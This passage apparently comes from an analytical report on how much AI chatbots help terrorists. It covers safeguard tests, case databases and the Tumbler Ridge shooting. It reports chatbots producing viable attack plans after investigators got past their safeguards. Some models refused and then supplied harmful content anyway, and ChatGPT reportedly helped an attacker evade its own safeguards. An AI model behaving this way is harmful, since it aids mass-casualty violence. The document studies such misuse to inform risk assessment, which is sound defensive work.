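Which models an attacker can reach depends partly on money and connections. For example, Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations must apply to use the same model under the name Claude Mythos 5.2. A lone extremist's application would probably be rejected, but an employee of an approved laboratory might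 not need to apply.

Open-weight models have no such check, though the largest are hard to run. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, gives the example of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which is too big to run on home hardware. Hadley calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because someone with better equipment could run the model and let others use it. An analyst should therefore not assume that an attacker can use only the models their own computers can run.

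### What tests of the models have found

Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works against terrorists' use of the internet. Hadley distinguishes what a model is capable of from what it is willing to do. Capability sets the outer limit of the help a model could give, and its guardrails determine how much of that help a user gets. An analyst setting a ceiling needs evidence of both, and three recent tests provide some.

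In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that two of the chatbots gave information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two for an attack on the electrical grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted every time, for example by refusing or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

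Investigators ran each chatbot only once, on one of the two scenarios assigned at random, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). If the four chatbots were equally easy to misuse, four successes in four attempts would rule out only success rates below about 47 percent by the usual statistical standard. GAO has not said which chatbot produced which plan. All four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. The results are good evidence that safeguards in early 2026 couldn't reliably stop a persistent user, but weaker evidence about current safeguards.

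Tech Against Terrorism ran a much broader test with much less effort per question. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, against the results of an equivalent web search. About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond the search results. The models refused outright in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent, they began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, so Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) argues that refusal rates should not be treated as safety ratings.

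Hadley calls every figure in the benchmark a lower bound, since the testers asked single questions and never followed up after a refusal. They also covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse, all in English. Hadley is right about the lack of follow-up, because a user who keeps trying will get at least as much help as one who asks once. But if the graders were too generous about what counts as usable, the true share could be lower than a third.

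The extremes also matter more than the average for a ceiling, because an attacker can choose the wording and use the one capable model that answers, even if twenty others refuse. Rewording a request without changing its technical content moved compliance from 17 to 42 percent. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online, and nine gave accurate instructions specific enough to act on.

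The sample included two open-weight models whose guardrails third parties had deliberately removed. One complied with 89 percent of requests and the other with 100 percent. Hadley notes that removing the guardrails can make a model perform worse, so a model that complies with every request may still be less capable than the original.

OpenAI tested capability more directly before it released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a well-equipped attacker and trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They used tasks related to creating biological threats, for which the model could browse the web, and hacking challenges. The resulting models performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both biology and cybersecurity.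 Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The margin was sometimes small. Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

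Hadley writes that, as far as Tech Against Terrorism knows, no major open-weight release has come with a published attempt by its developer to strip the guardrails. OpenAI's study comes close, but Wallace and colleagues set out to measure how capable a misused model could become, and Hadley wants developers to measure how well the guardrails resist removal.

This kind of worst-case test comes closest to establishing a ceiling, but it can't prove one. Wallace and colleagues made gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, but someone with more time or a better method might make it more dangerous. The other two tests have the same limitation, because a successful test shows only the least a model can do. Zhang cites a similar warning from David Krueger, a machine learning professor at Mila, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but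 not that it is safe. The analyst therefore has a floor for the attacker and a floor for the model, and has to estimate how far above them the ceiling lies.

### From a harmful answer to uplift

As in the Las Vegas case, uplift depends on what the attacker already knew and what they did with the answer, not only on whether the answer was harmful. The tests give fairly good evidence that some answers were correct, but they can't show uplift without reference to a particular attacker.

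GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" and finds that the chatbots helped by assembling it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. This comparison is an estimate, since all four runs used a chatbot. If it is right and a chatbot saves four weeks, that is less than 4 percent of the time the Norwegian attacker spent preparing. But the same saving could decide whether Zhang's invented gang attacks at all, because the gang gives up after a week.

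Terrorism researchers disagree about how much such help matters. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, expects more attacks that involve AI but doubts that AI will make them more successful. In the same article, Hadley says that models let people without much time or ability get further, and compares having a chatbot to having a bomb-making coach instead of a manual. Hadley concedes that a determined person will eventually find most of the information.

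Much of this disagreement is over which attackers to worry about. Dass's doubt applies to someone who already has a manual and the skill to follow it. Hadley is more concerned about young people who radicalize themselves online, and argues that small amounts of advice and encouragement add up over a long conversation. If so, much of the harm would come from people who would otherwise never have tried, and a profile of an existing attacker leaves them out.

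Real attempts show that access to a model isn't enough. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. The safeguards may have stopped them, the answers may have been wrong, or building a missile may have been too hard. An analyst would need to know which, because safeguards matter only as long as no comparable model will answer, but missiles would still be hard to build if one did. Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI assisted, so some attackers do use what chatbots tell them, but the count doesn't show how they would have done without AI.

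The tests are most useful for removing a false limit from the ceiling. After GAO's results, an analyst needs separate evidence to assume that chatbot refusals would keep an attacker from getting a certain kind of help. The analyst should suppose that a determined attacker can get the help, and then estimate how much difference it would make to that attacker.

### How quickly a ceiling dates

Some parts of a ceiling go out of date faster than others. A group's money and membership may change little in a year, while the models available to it can change several times. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and warned, in a passage Zhang quotes, that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime".

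Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model explains the difficulty. Anthropic uses "rule-out" tests, which are easier than the real task. If a model fails one, it almost certainly can't do the real task, which puts a ceiling on its ability. The test gives no ceiling for a model that passes, which might be just capable enough to pass or far more capable. Opus 4.6 was approaching or surpassing high scores on these tests. Parts of the threshold also involved questions that nobody yet knew how to measure well.

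Anthropic still judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for the more serious chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The warning was about the quality of the evidence. Its phrase "under the current regime" leaves open the possibility that better tests could give a clear answer again. Krueger is more pessimistic and doesn't expect any amount of investment to solve the problem in the foreseeable future.

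Later releases suggest that the warning was reasonable. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 threshold when it can in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2. Anthropic can still rule out the threshold, but it now relies more on judgment and less on a model's clear failure.

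The tests also become outdated, and the thresholds change. MCNAIR's outside review, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, found that Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026, before either Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR urged the company to develop new tests with outside groups and run more evaluations with human participants. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an update to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Two judgments that a model is "below the threshold" may therefore refer to different thresholds.

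For attackers who depend on open-weight models, the analyst can estimate how long a ceiling will last. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that these models lag the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that lag holds, open-weight models would match Opus 4.6 between August 2026 and February 2027, and their users could remove the safeguards. A ceiling that relies on a closed model's safeguards to keep a capability out of reach would last until then at most.

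The lag varies by task. Hadley describes a July 2026 evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies in which Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. On that evidence, an attacker limited to open-weight models had a lower ceiling in July than one who could misuse the best closed models. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, its model, four days after the evaluation came out, so an analyst who had based a ceiling on older open-weight models would have needed to revise it.

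### Three ways to respond

An analyst can update the profile whenever an important model appears, which keeps the estimate tied to a real attacker. If the profile lists the parts of the ceiling separately, the analyst can often update only the entries for the models and keep those for money and helpers. The main drawback is delay. ISWAP's AI training began in 2023, but Juelich's study didn't come out until July 2026. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November, so a stronger model may well come out before an update is finished. The profile also covers only one attacker.

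An analyst can also set a ceiling for a class of attackers, such as individuals with less than $50,000 and up to a year to spend. One update then covers everyone in the class, including people who haven't attacked yet. But the bound is looser, because the ceiling has to fit the most capable member. A virologist and someone who left school at 16 could both belong to this class, and a ceiling high enough for the virologist would greatly overstate what the other could do. Zhang's six attributes can divide the class more finely, but every division adds another ceiling to estimate and keep up to date. Profiles of real attackers can help the analyst decide which divisions justify the extra work.

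The most cautious approach is to assume the strongest plausible attacker. OpenAI did this when it trained gpt-oss for misuse, and Anthropic does something similar when it counts the highest score from any version of a model, including versions without safeguards. This approach requires little evidence about particular people, and the resulting bound should hold for longer. But the errors from generous assumptions multiply. If an analyst overestimates the chance of success by half at each of four steps, the overall estimate is about five times too high. A developer that acts on such an estimate may restrict a model that legitimate scientists and security researchers need.

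The strongest attacker may gain the least from a model, so a developer that tested only for help to a state intelligence service could find little uplift and miss a large gain for a student working alone. The developer should therefore assume the worst case for how well the attacker uses the model, but still compare several levels of prior skill.

The right choice depends on whether the developer can change course after release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so it makes sense to assume the strongest plausible attacker before release and accept that some useful models will come out later or not at all. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw access when new evidence arrives, so it is probably worth the extra work to set ceilings for a few classes of attackers and check them against up-to-date profiles of real ones.

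## Gaps and biases in the public record of AI misuse

An analyst who wants to check a ceiling against real attackers needs known cases. Several research groups now collect plots and attacks in which somebody used AI, and their lists range from about a dozen cases to more than thirty. The lists prove that such use happens, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens or what difference it makes, because nobody knows how many cases are missing or how those differ from the known ones.

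### What the collections count

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, looked for cases in Europe and North America. Its October 2026 paper, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the beginning of 2025, but analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part. These figures probably don't conflict, since "at least eleven" leaves room for a twelfth. Only the count of eleven has a starting date, so the twelfth plot may date from before 2025, and eleven is the safer number for working out a yearly rate.

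Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit, tracks cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. By July 2026, it had listed more than 30 cases involving at least 11 AI tools. It links these cases to more than 70 deaths.

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a database that covers only 2025. It contains plots and attacks in which the perpetrators used AI for operational planning, including learning about methods, making images of the planned attack and refining tactics in conversation.

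| Collection | What counts as a case | Period | Region | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT | Terrorist or extremist plot involving generative AI | January 2025 to October 2026 | Europe and North America | At least 11 (12 analyzed) |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Plot or attack with AI as an operational assistant | Up to July 2026 | Wider, including India | More than 30 |
| Broekaert and Webber | Plot or attack with AI used for operational planning | 2025 | No limit specified | A "notable rise" |

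All three lists leave out propaganda, which is probably the more common use. Adding their totals could count some plots more than once, because a European plot from 2025 could be on all three. ICCT's list and the tracker together have about 30 cases if all eleven of ICCT's plots are also in the tracker, and more than 40 if none are.

The lists also depend on what their compilers count as terrorism, which is getting harder to decide. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026), a review of 41 official reports from 23 EU countries, found that the boundaries between ideologies are increasingly blurred. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) deals with this by comparing four categories of attacker. A list restricted to terrorists might exclude a school shooter with no clear ideology. Including or excluding an attack like the one at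 Tumbler Ridge, which killed eight people, would change a total of about 70 deaths by more than a tenth.

### How large a share of all plots

A count of AI cases means little without the number of plots in which attackers did not use AI. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted 45 attacks in the EU in 2025, and its annual totals normally include failed and foiled attacks. Zoschak and Keneally's review for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 74 attacks and plots in the United States that year, bringing the combined total to 119.

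ICCT's eleven plots are spread over about 22 months, an average of six a year, which is 5 percent of 119. Even if all eleven had taken place in 2025, the share would be only 9 percent. ICCT also covers Canada and European countries outside the EU, so the right denominator is larger than 119 and both figures are rough overestimates of the share of *known* AI cases.

The true share could still be much higher, because investigators haven't checked every plot for AI use and haven't always published what they found. Suppose that of the 119 plots, investigators found AI use in 6, looked for it and found none in 33, and reported nothing about it for the other 80. Among plots with an answer, the share would be 6 out of 39, or 15 percent. None of the three collections lists plots in which investigators looked for AI use and found none, which an analyst needs to calculate the rate.

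Disinformation researchers have better data on this, because the EU's diplomatic service records foreign influence operations whether or not they involve AI, and notes which ones do. According to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project against disinformation, one in four of the incidents the service detected in 2025 used AI to produce or distribute content. Analysts can miss good AI-generated text and may never detect the best operations at all. But the figure is a share of a known total, so it can be compared with next year's. Terrorism databases could also track AI use by adding one field with the options "yes", "no" and "unknown".

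### Why "linked to AI" does not mean "caused by AI"

A tracker can link a death to AI if the attacker used a chatbot while preparing. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. If that is right, a tracker can count every death in the explosion as linked to AI. But to attribute any of those deaths to ChatGPT, an analyst would need evidence that without it the group could not have learned the same things or would have built a less deadly device.

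For example, if an attack kills ten people and the same attacker would have killed eight without AI, ten deaths are linked to AI and two are due to it. If a chatbot's bad advice made the attack less deadly, the number due to AI would be negative, but the number linked to it would still be ten.

The number of attacks linked to chatbots will also grow as chatbots become more popular, even if they don't help attackers. If half the people in an age group use a chatbot, about half the attackers of that age will probably have a chat history too. Some will have asked about their plans, just as earlier attackers typed such questions into search engines.

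There are too few cases to measure AI's effect by comparing plots that used it with plots that didn't. Suppose half of the plots without AI succeed. Even if AI made no difference, at least five of six plots with AI would succeed about 11 percent of the time by chance. The attackers who use AI may also be younger, more patient or worse connected than the others, and each of these differences would affect their success.

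Some links between AI and attacks concern motivation more than ability. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot that he treated as a girlfriend. Those conversations may have strengthened his resolve, but they did not obviously make any step of the attack easier. A profile should record such influence separately because it can affect how many people attack rather than how capable each one is.

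Claims tend to lose careful distinctions as they spread. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), another AI-generated entry in its incident database, calls AI's role "pivotal" on the grounds that chatbots provided information that facilitated harm. Specialists can make such mistakes too. ICCT writes that a third of the 27 models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark gave helpful responses, but the nonprofit had found that a third of the *responses* were helpful.

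### Where cases drop out of view

A case enters one of these collections only if somebody notices the AI use, a record of it survives, the record's holder releases it, and a reporter writes about it in a language the researchers can search. The Tumbler Ridge case met all of these conditions, but slowly, and the AI use nearly went unnoticed.

OpenAI banned one of the attacker's ChatGPT accounts in June 2025, more than seven months before the shooting, CP24 (2026) reported. Staff considered contacting the police but decided the conversations did not warrant it. OpenAI discovered the attacker's second account only after police named the attacker, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). If the attacker had given up the plan, the public would probably never have heard of either account. The same must be true of many people who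 asked a chatbot about violence and then did nothing.

Records can disappear or never exist. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record on a company's servers, so investigators would have to find the conversation on the device. These users, some of whom chose such models to avoid attention, are therefore probably under-represented in every collection.

When a record survives, its holder may not release it. In March, a Canadian judge gave OpenAI 14 days to hand the records of both Tumbler Ridge accounts to the police, CFJC Today reported. The police's court filing about the weapons was made public, but with parts blacked out. OpenAI also refused to share the chat history with the government of British Columbia, according to Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. Companies have some good reasons to refuse, such as users'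 privacy and continuing investigations. They also have an interest in keeping embarrassing conversations private, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to a refusal.

Reporters then choose among the cases they hear about. Deadly attacks are more newsworthy than plots that police stopped, and well-known chatbots make better headlines than obscure ones. A case can also attract attention on very little evidence. ICCT begins its analysis with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police alleged that the suspect had used AI "in the potential planning of an attack" and released few other details.

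Language and distance keep more cases out of the public record. Before Juelich published her interviews, a researcher searching English-language court reports would have found nothing about Boko Haram's AI units.

Most cases can be lost even if each stage keeps at least half of those that reach it. Suppose investigators notice half of all cases, records survive in 80 percent of those, the holders release half of the surviving records, reporters cover 70 percent of the released records, and researchers find 70 percent of the coverage. The share that reaches a collection is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.098, or about one case in ten. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

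The table shows how much the answer depends on them. It starts from the two published counts, rounded to 30 for Tech Against Terrorism and 11 for ICCT.

| Share of cases that surface | Real cases behind 30 known ones | Real cases behind ICCT's 11 | ICCT's region, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 60 | 22 | 12 |
| One in ten | 300 | 110 | 60 |
| One in twenty | 600 | 220 | 120 |

The last column allows a rough check. If only one case in twenty surfaced, there would be about 120 plots a year with AI in Europe and North America, as many as all the attacks and plots that Europol and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted in 2025. Either nearly every plot would have to involve AI, or the authorities would have to miss a large number of plots entirely. They could miss vague plans that people soon dropped, but for plots serious enough to appear in official counts, the share that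 surfaces is probably well above one in twenty. This check isn't possible in places where nobody counts plots carefully.

### How the gaps distort what remains

The collections are unrepresentative as well as too small, because successful attacks become public more often than failed ones. For example, if 10 of 100 plots using AI succeed, and 9 of the successes but only 18 of the 90 failures become known, researchers will see 27 plots, a third of them successful, when the true success rate is 10 percent. Someone who compared that third with the success rate in a more complete database of plots without AI might conclude that AI had made attackers far more dangerous.

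Changes in company policy can also create false trends. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that OpenAI has since strengthened its rules for referring users to the police, and would now report the account it banned in 2025. This is likely to bring more cases to light. If the true number of cases stayed at 200 a year but the share that became public rose from 5 to 10 percent, the known cases would double from 10 to 20. Broekaert and Webber's "notable rise" in 2025 may well be real, given how fast people adopted chatbots, but part of any rise will come from police and reporters having learned to look for chatbot use.

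The bias can also reinforce itself. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it more. Once a few cases have made headlines, detectives ask for chat logs more often and editors give the results more space. The added attention helps uncover cases that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but it makes yearly counts hard to compare.

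### What company threat reports add

AI companies are the only organizations that routinely see misuse before anyone is hurt, so their threat reports cover some of the abandoned and unsuccessful attempts that courts and newspapers miss. These reports are the best evidence on cyber misuse because an intruder may send a model thousands of requests, each a record of what the intruder wanted.

But most reports cover only cases the company chose because they were interesting and safe to describe, and these usually end with the company stopping the user. Readers learn about the accounts it caught, but seldom how many it reviewed, how many turned out to be harmless, or how many it later found it had missed. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a report written in the summer of 2025 could have presented the ban as a success.

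The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people using them. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had two accounts, so the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study may belong to fewer than 832 people, though a gang may also share one account. Adding up several companies' reports makes the number of people even harder to estimate. If three companies ban 40, 30 and 30 accounts for the same kind of misuse, and each person has only one account with each company, between 40 and 100 people could be behind them. The companies could narrow that range by confidentially comparing identifying details and publishing only the total.

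The motives that critics saw behind Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 could bias any company's reports, though they don't make a report false. Statements that embarrass the company, such as OpenAI's admission that it had missed a second account, deserve more weight than estimates of how much a model helped.

### Tumbler Ridge and the missing logs

On February 10, 2026, the attacker killed two family members at home and then five pupils and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before dying by suicide. Another 27 people were injured. For more than seven months, families, officials and the public had almost no information about what ChatGPT had told the attacker.

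Early coverage had already caused confusion. The Wall Street Journal reported in a headline that OpenAI employees had raised alarms about the suspect months earlier. According to iNFOnews, a police spokesperson called the headline "somewhat misleading" because readers could easily think the company had warned the police. The article itself made clear that OpenAI had flagged the account internally but contacted the authorities only after the shooting.

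The American magazine Mother Jones published the first public account of the conversations on September 24, quoting some excerpts and describing others. Vennavally-Rao reports that its journalist, Mark Follman, had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people who knew about the matter. According to Follman's article, ChatGPT sometimes refused the attacker's requests, but it also discussed violence at length and helped the attacker get around its own safeguards. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions. The Brandon Sun's *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) points out that Follman's article did not disclose its sources.

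British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said on the day the article appeared that she was shocked by the details, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). By the next evening, the Canadian government had said the article raised serious questions about OpenAI. The article can't have prompted the province's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Sharma had announced three days earlier. OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history, so Sharma apparently couldn't check the excerpts against the original.

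The article may still be accurate. Follman read a large part of the material directly, and journalists often have to protect their sources. OpenAI didn't confirm the excerpts, but there is no report that it disputed them. On the NATO scale, the claim that the attacker used two ChatGPT accounts deserves a 2 or better, since OpenAI acknowledged both and a court ordered it to produce their records. Claims about what ChatGPT wrote deserved a 3 in September, because they came from one article and outsiders couldn't see the rest of the conversations.

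The missing parts matter because excerpts are never a random sample. If an article describes the twenty most disturbing of an account's thousand exchanges, readers can learn what the chatbot was capable of writing, but not how often it refused, whether the attacker acted on its answers, or whether the most alarming exchanges took place a week or a year before the attack. The analyst needs all three to estimate uplift.

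Outsiders may soon be able to check what ChatGPT wrote. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported on December 5 that a California judge had ordered the conversations made public in the lawsuits. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reported that most of the redactions will also be removed. If the records match the excerpts, the claims about what ChatGPT wrote could rise to a 1.

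Even complete logs would leave much of the uplift question open. They can't show what the attacker already knew or had read elsewhere, and a lack of information may not have been the main obstacle. In March, police were still trying to trace several of the firearms, and how the attacker got them could matter more for a profile than anything in the conversations. The logs might be better evidence of whether months of discussing violence with a chatbot made an attack more likely.

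### Efficiency, capability and the dispute over both

Specialists who know mostly the same cases disagree about how worried to be. Skeptics in terrorism studies accept that generative AI makes research, translation and propaganda faster and cheaper, but they see little evidence that it has greatly increased what terrorists can do. They argue that terrorists usually prefer cheap, reliable and adaptable tools, and that many feared uses of AI are still hypothetical. Earlier alarms support their caution. President Obama warned in 2009 of terrorist attacks carried out with "a few key strokes", but no one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization.

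Hadley, of Tech Against Terrorism, accepts nearly all of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. Hadley argues that an open-weight model without its guardrails is close to what terrorists have always looked for, because it is cheap, easy to adapt and, on private hardware, very hard to detect. Hadley cites the cases in the tracker as proof of operational use and the nonprofit's benchmark as proof that safeguards fail. Hadley also argues that court cases are a lagging indicator, because they concern conduct from months or years earlier, and that they include only people prosecutors charged.

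Some of this disagreement comes from definitions. Tech Against Terrorism measures uplift by comparing a model's answer with the results of a web search, while the skeptics ask whether attacks have become more numerous, more deadly or different in kind. A chatbot can easily provide uplift by the first measure but not the second, for example if it saves an attacker ten hours of searching before an attack that would have happened anyway. Under the broader definition of uplift, which includes speed and cost, the skeptics' "efficiency" also counts as uplift, so they dispute only its size and importance.

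Hadley and the skeptics also have real disagreements, some of which better evidence could settle. One is how to interpret the lack of known cases. The skeptics treat it as a reason for doubt, while Hadley expects the known cases to be a small and outdated part of the total. Hadley has the better argument for uses that leave few traces. In May 2026, skeptics could still cite the view that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI, and Juelich's study came out two months later. For mass-casualty attacks, the lack of known cases is better evidence, because the public would almost certainly hear about an attack.

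Hadley worries most about individuals who radicalize themselves online. The skeptics reply that people still become terrorists mainly through relationships with others, and that no one has shown how a chatbot could automate that process. The Tumbler Ridge logs may contain relevant evidence, but one case couldn't settle the disagreement.

Each side also thinks a more speculative danger is taking attention from a more pressing one. The skeptics think the speculative danger is terrorism transformed by AI, which could draw money away from ordinary counterterrorism. Hadley thinks it is the loss of human control over AI, which attracts far more funding than terrorist misuse does. This part of the dispute is about priorities, so documenting more cases won't resolve it.

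So far, European security services' assessments fit the skeptics' view better. Lecerf and colleagues found that these services consider the terrorist threat "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed", with national assessments broadly unchanged from the year before. But most of the reports they read came out in 2025, before the strongest current models. A stable threat level could also result from two changes that cancel out, such as more capable attackers and better policing.

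A researcher can accept evidence from both sides. Broekaert helped compile the database that records a surge in AI use and also wrote, with Clarke, a paper that aims for a "grounded and sober understanding" of what AI could do for the Islamic State. On the public evidence, attackers do use AI, their use is probably growing, and safeguards often fail to stop it. There is no good evidence yet that AI has made attacks in general much more successful or more deadly, but the collections are so incomplete that they could easily miss a moderate effect.

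### What the record supports in each domain

The public record can be used to count cases in which attackers used AI, to establish the minimum a particular attacker can do, and to estimate uplift, in increasing order of difficulty. How well it supports each of these varies by domain because the evidence reaches the public in different ways.

Cyber misuse leaves the most evidence. AI companies can see the requests, security firms can examine the malicious programs, and victims' computers keep logs. A count of known cases is still a minimum, since it leaves out people who use models that nobody monitors. Comparing established hacking groups, such as the ShinyHunters affiliates, before and after they started using AI would be the most direct way to estimate uplift in any domain, but it would require dates and failure rates that companies rarely publish.

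When an attacker uses guns, bombs or vehicles, the public usually learns about the attack but not the preparation. A completed attack is therefore good evidence of the least the attacker was capable of. Police and companies hold the chat logs, and investigators seldom describe what the attacker could have done without AI. Releasing full logs to vetted researchers would help more than publishing excerpts, and would avoid giving instructions to imitators.

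Chemical and biological weapons have the thinnest public record and the greatest potential for harm. Skeptics note that even al-Qaeda, which invested heavily in such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, has not shown a serious capability. With so few attempts, the absence of known AI-assisted cases isn't very reassuring. If researchers examined 100 plots and found none in which AI helped with a biological weapon, the true share could still be as high as 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Governments and companies also have strong reasons to keep the details of any such case secret, so estimates of uplift will have to rely on controlled trials. Companies could still publish how many serious attempts they found and roughly how far each got.

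| Domain | Count of AI use | Floor for a named attacker | Uplift estimate | Disclosures that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Yes, as a minimum | Yes, but often only with AI's help included | Not yet; possible for groups active before they used AI | Dates and failure rates before and after AI; totals across companies that count each user once; which steps the AI carried out |
| Conventional violence | Yes, as a minimum | Yes, from completed attacks | No | Full, dated logs for vetted researchers; plots in which investigators looked for AI and found none; failed attempts |
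| Chemical and biological | No; too few public cases and too much secrecy | Only for a few past groups, nearly all without AI | No; controlled trials are the better source | Yearly numbers of serious attempts and the general stage each reached, without technical detail |
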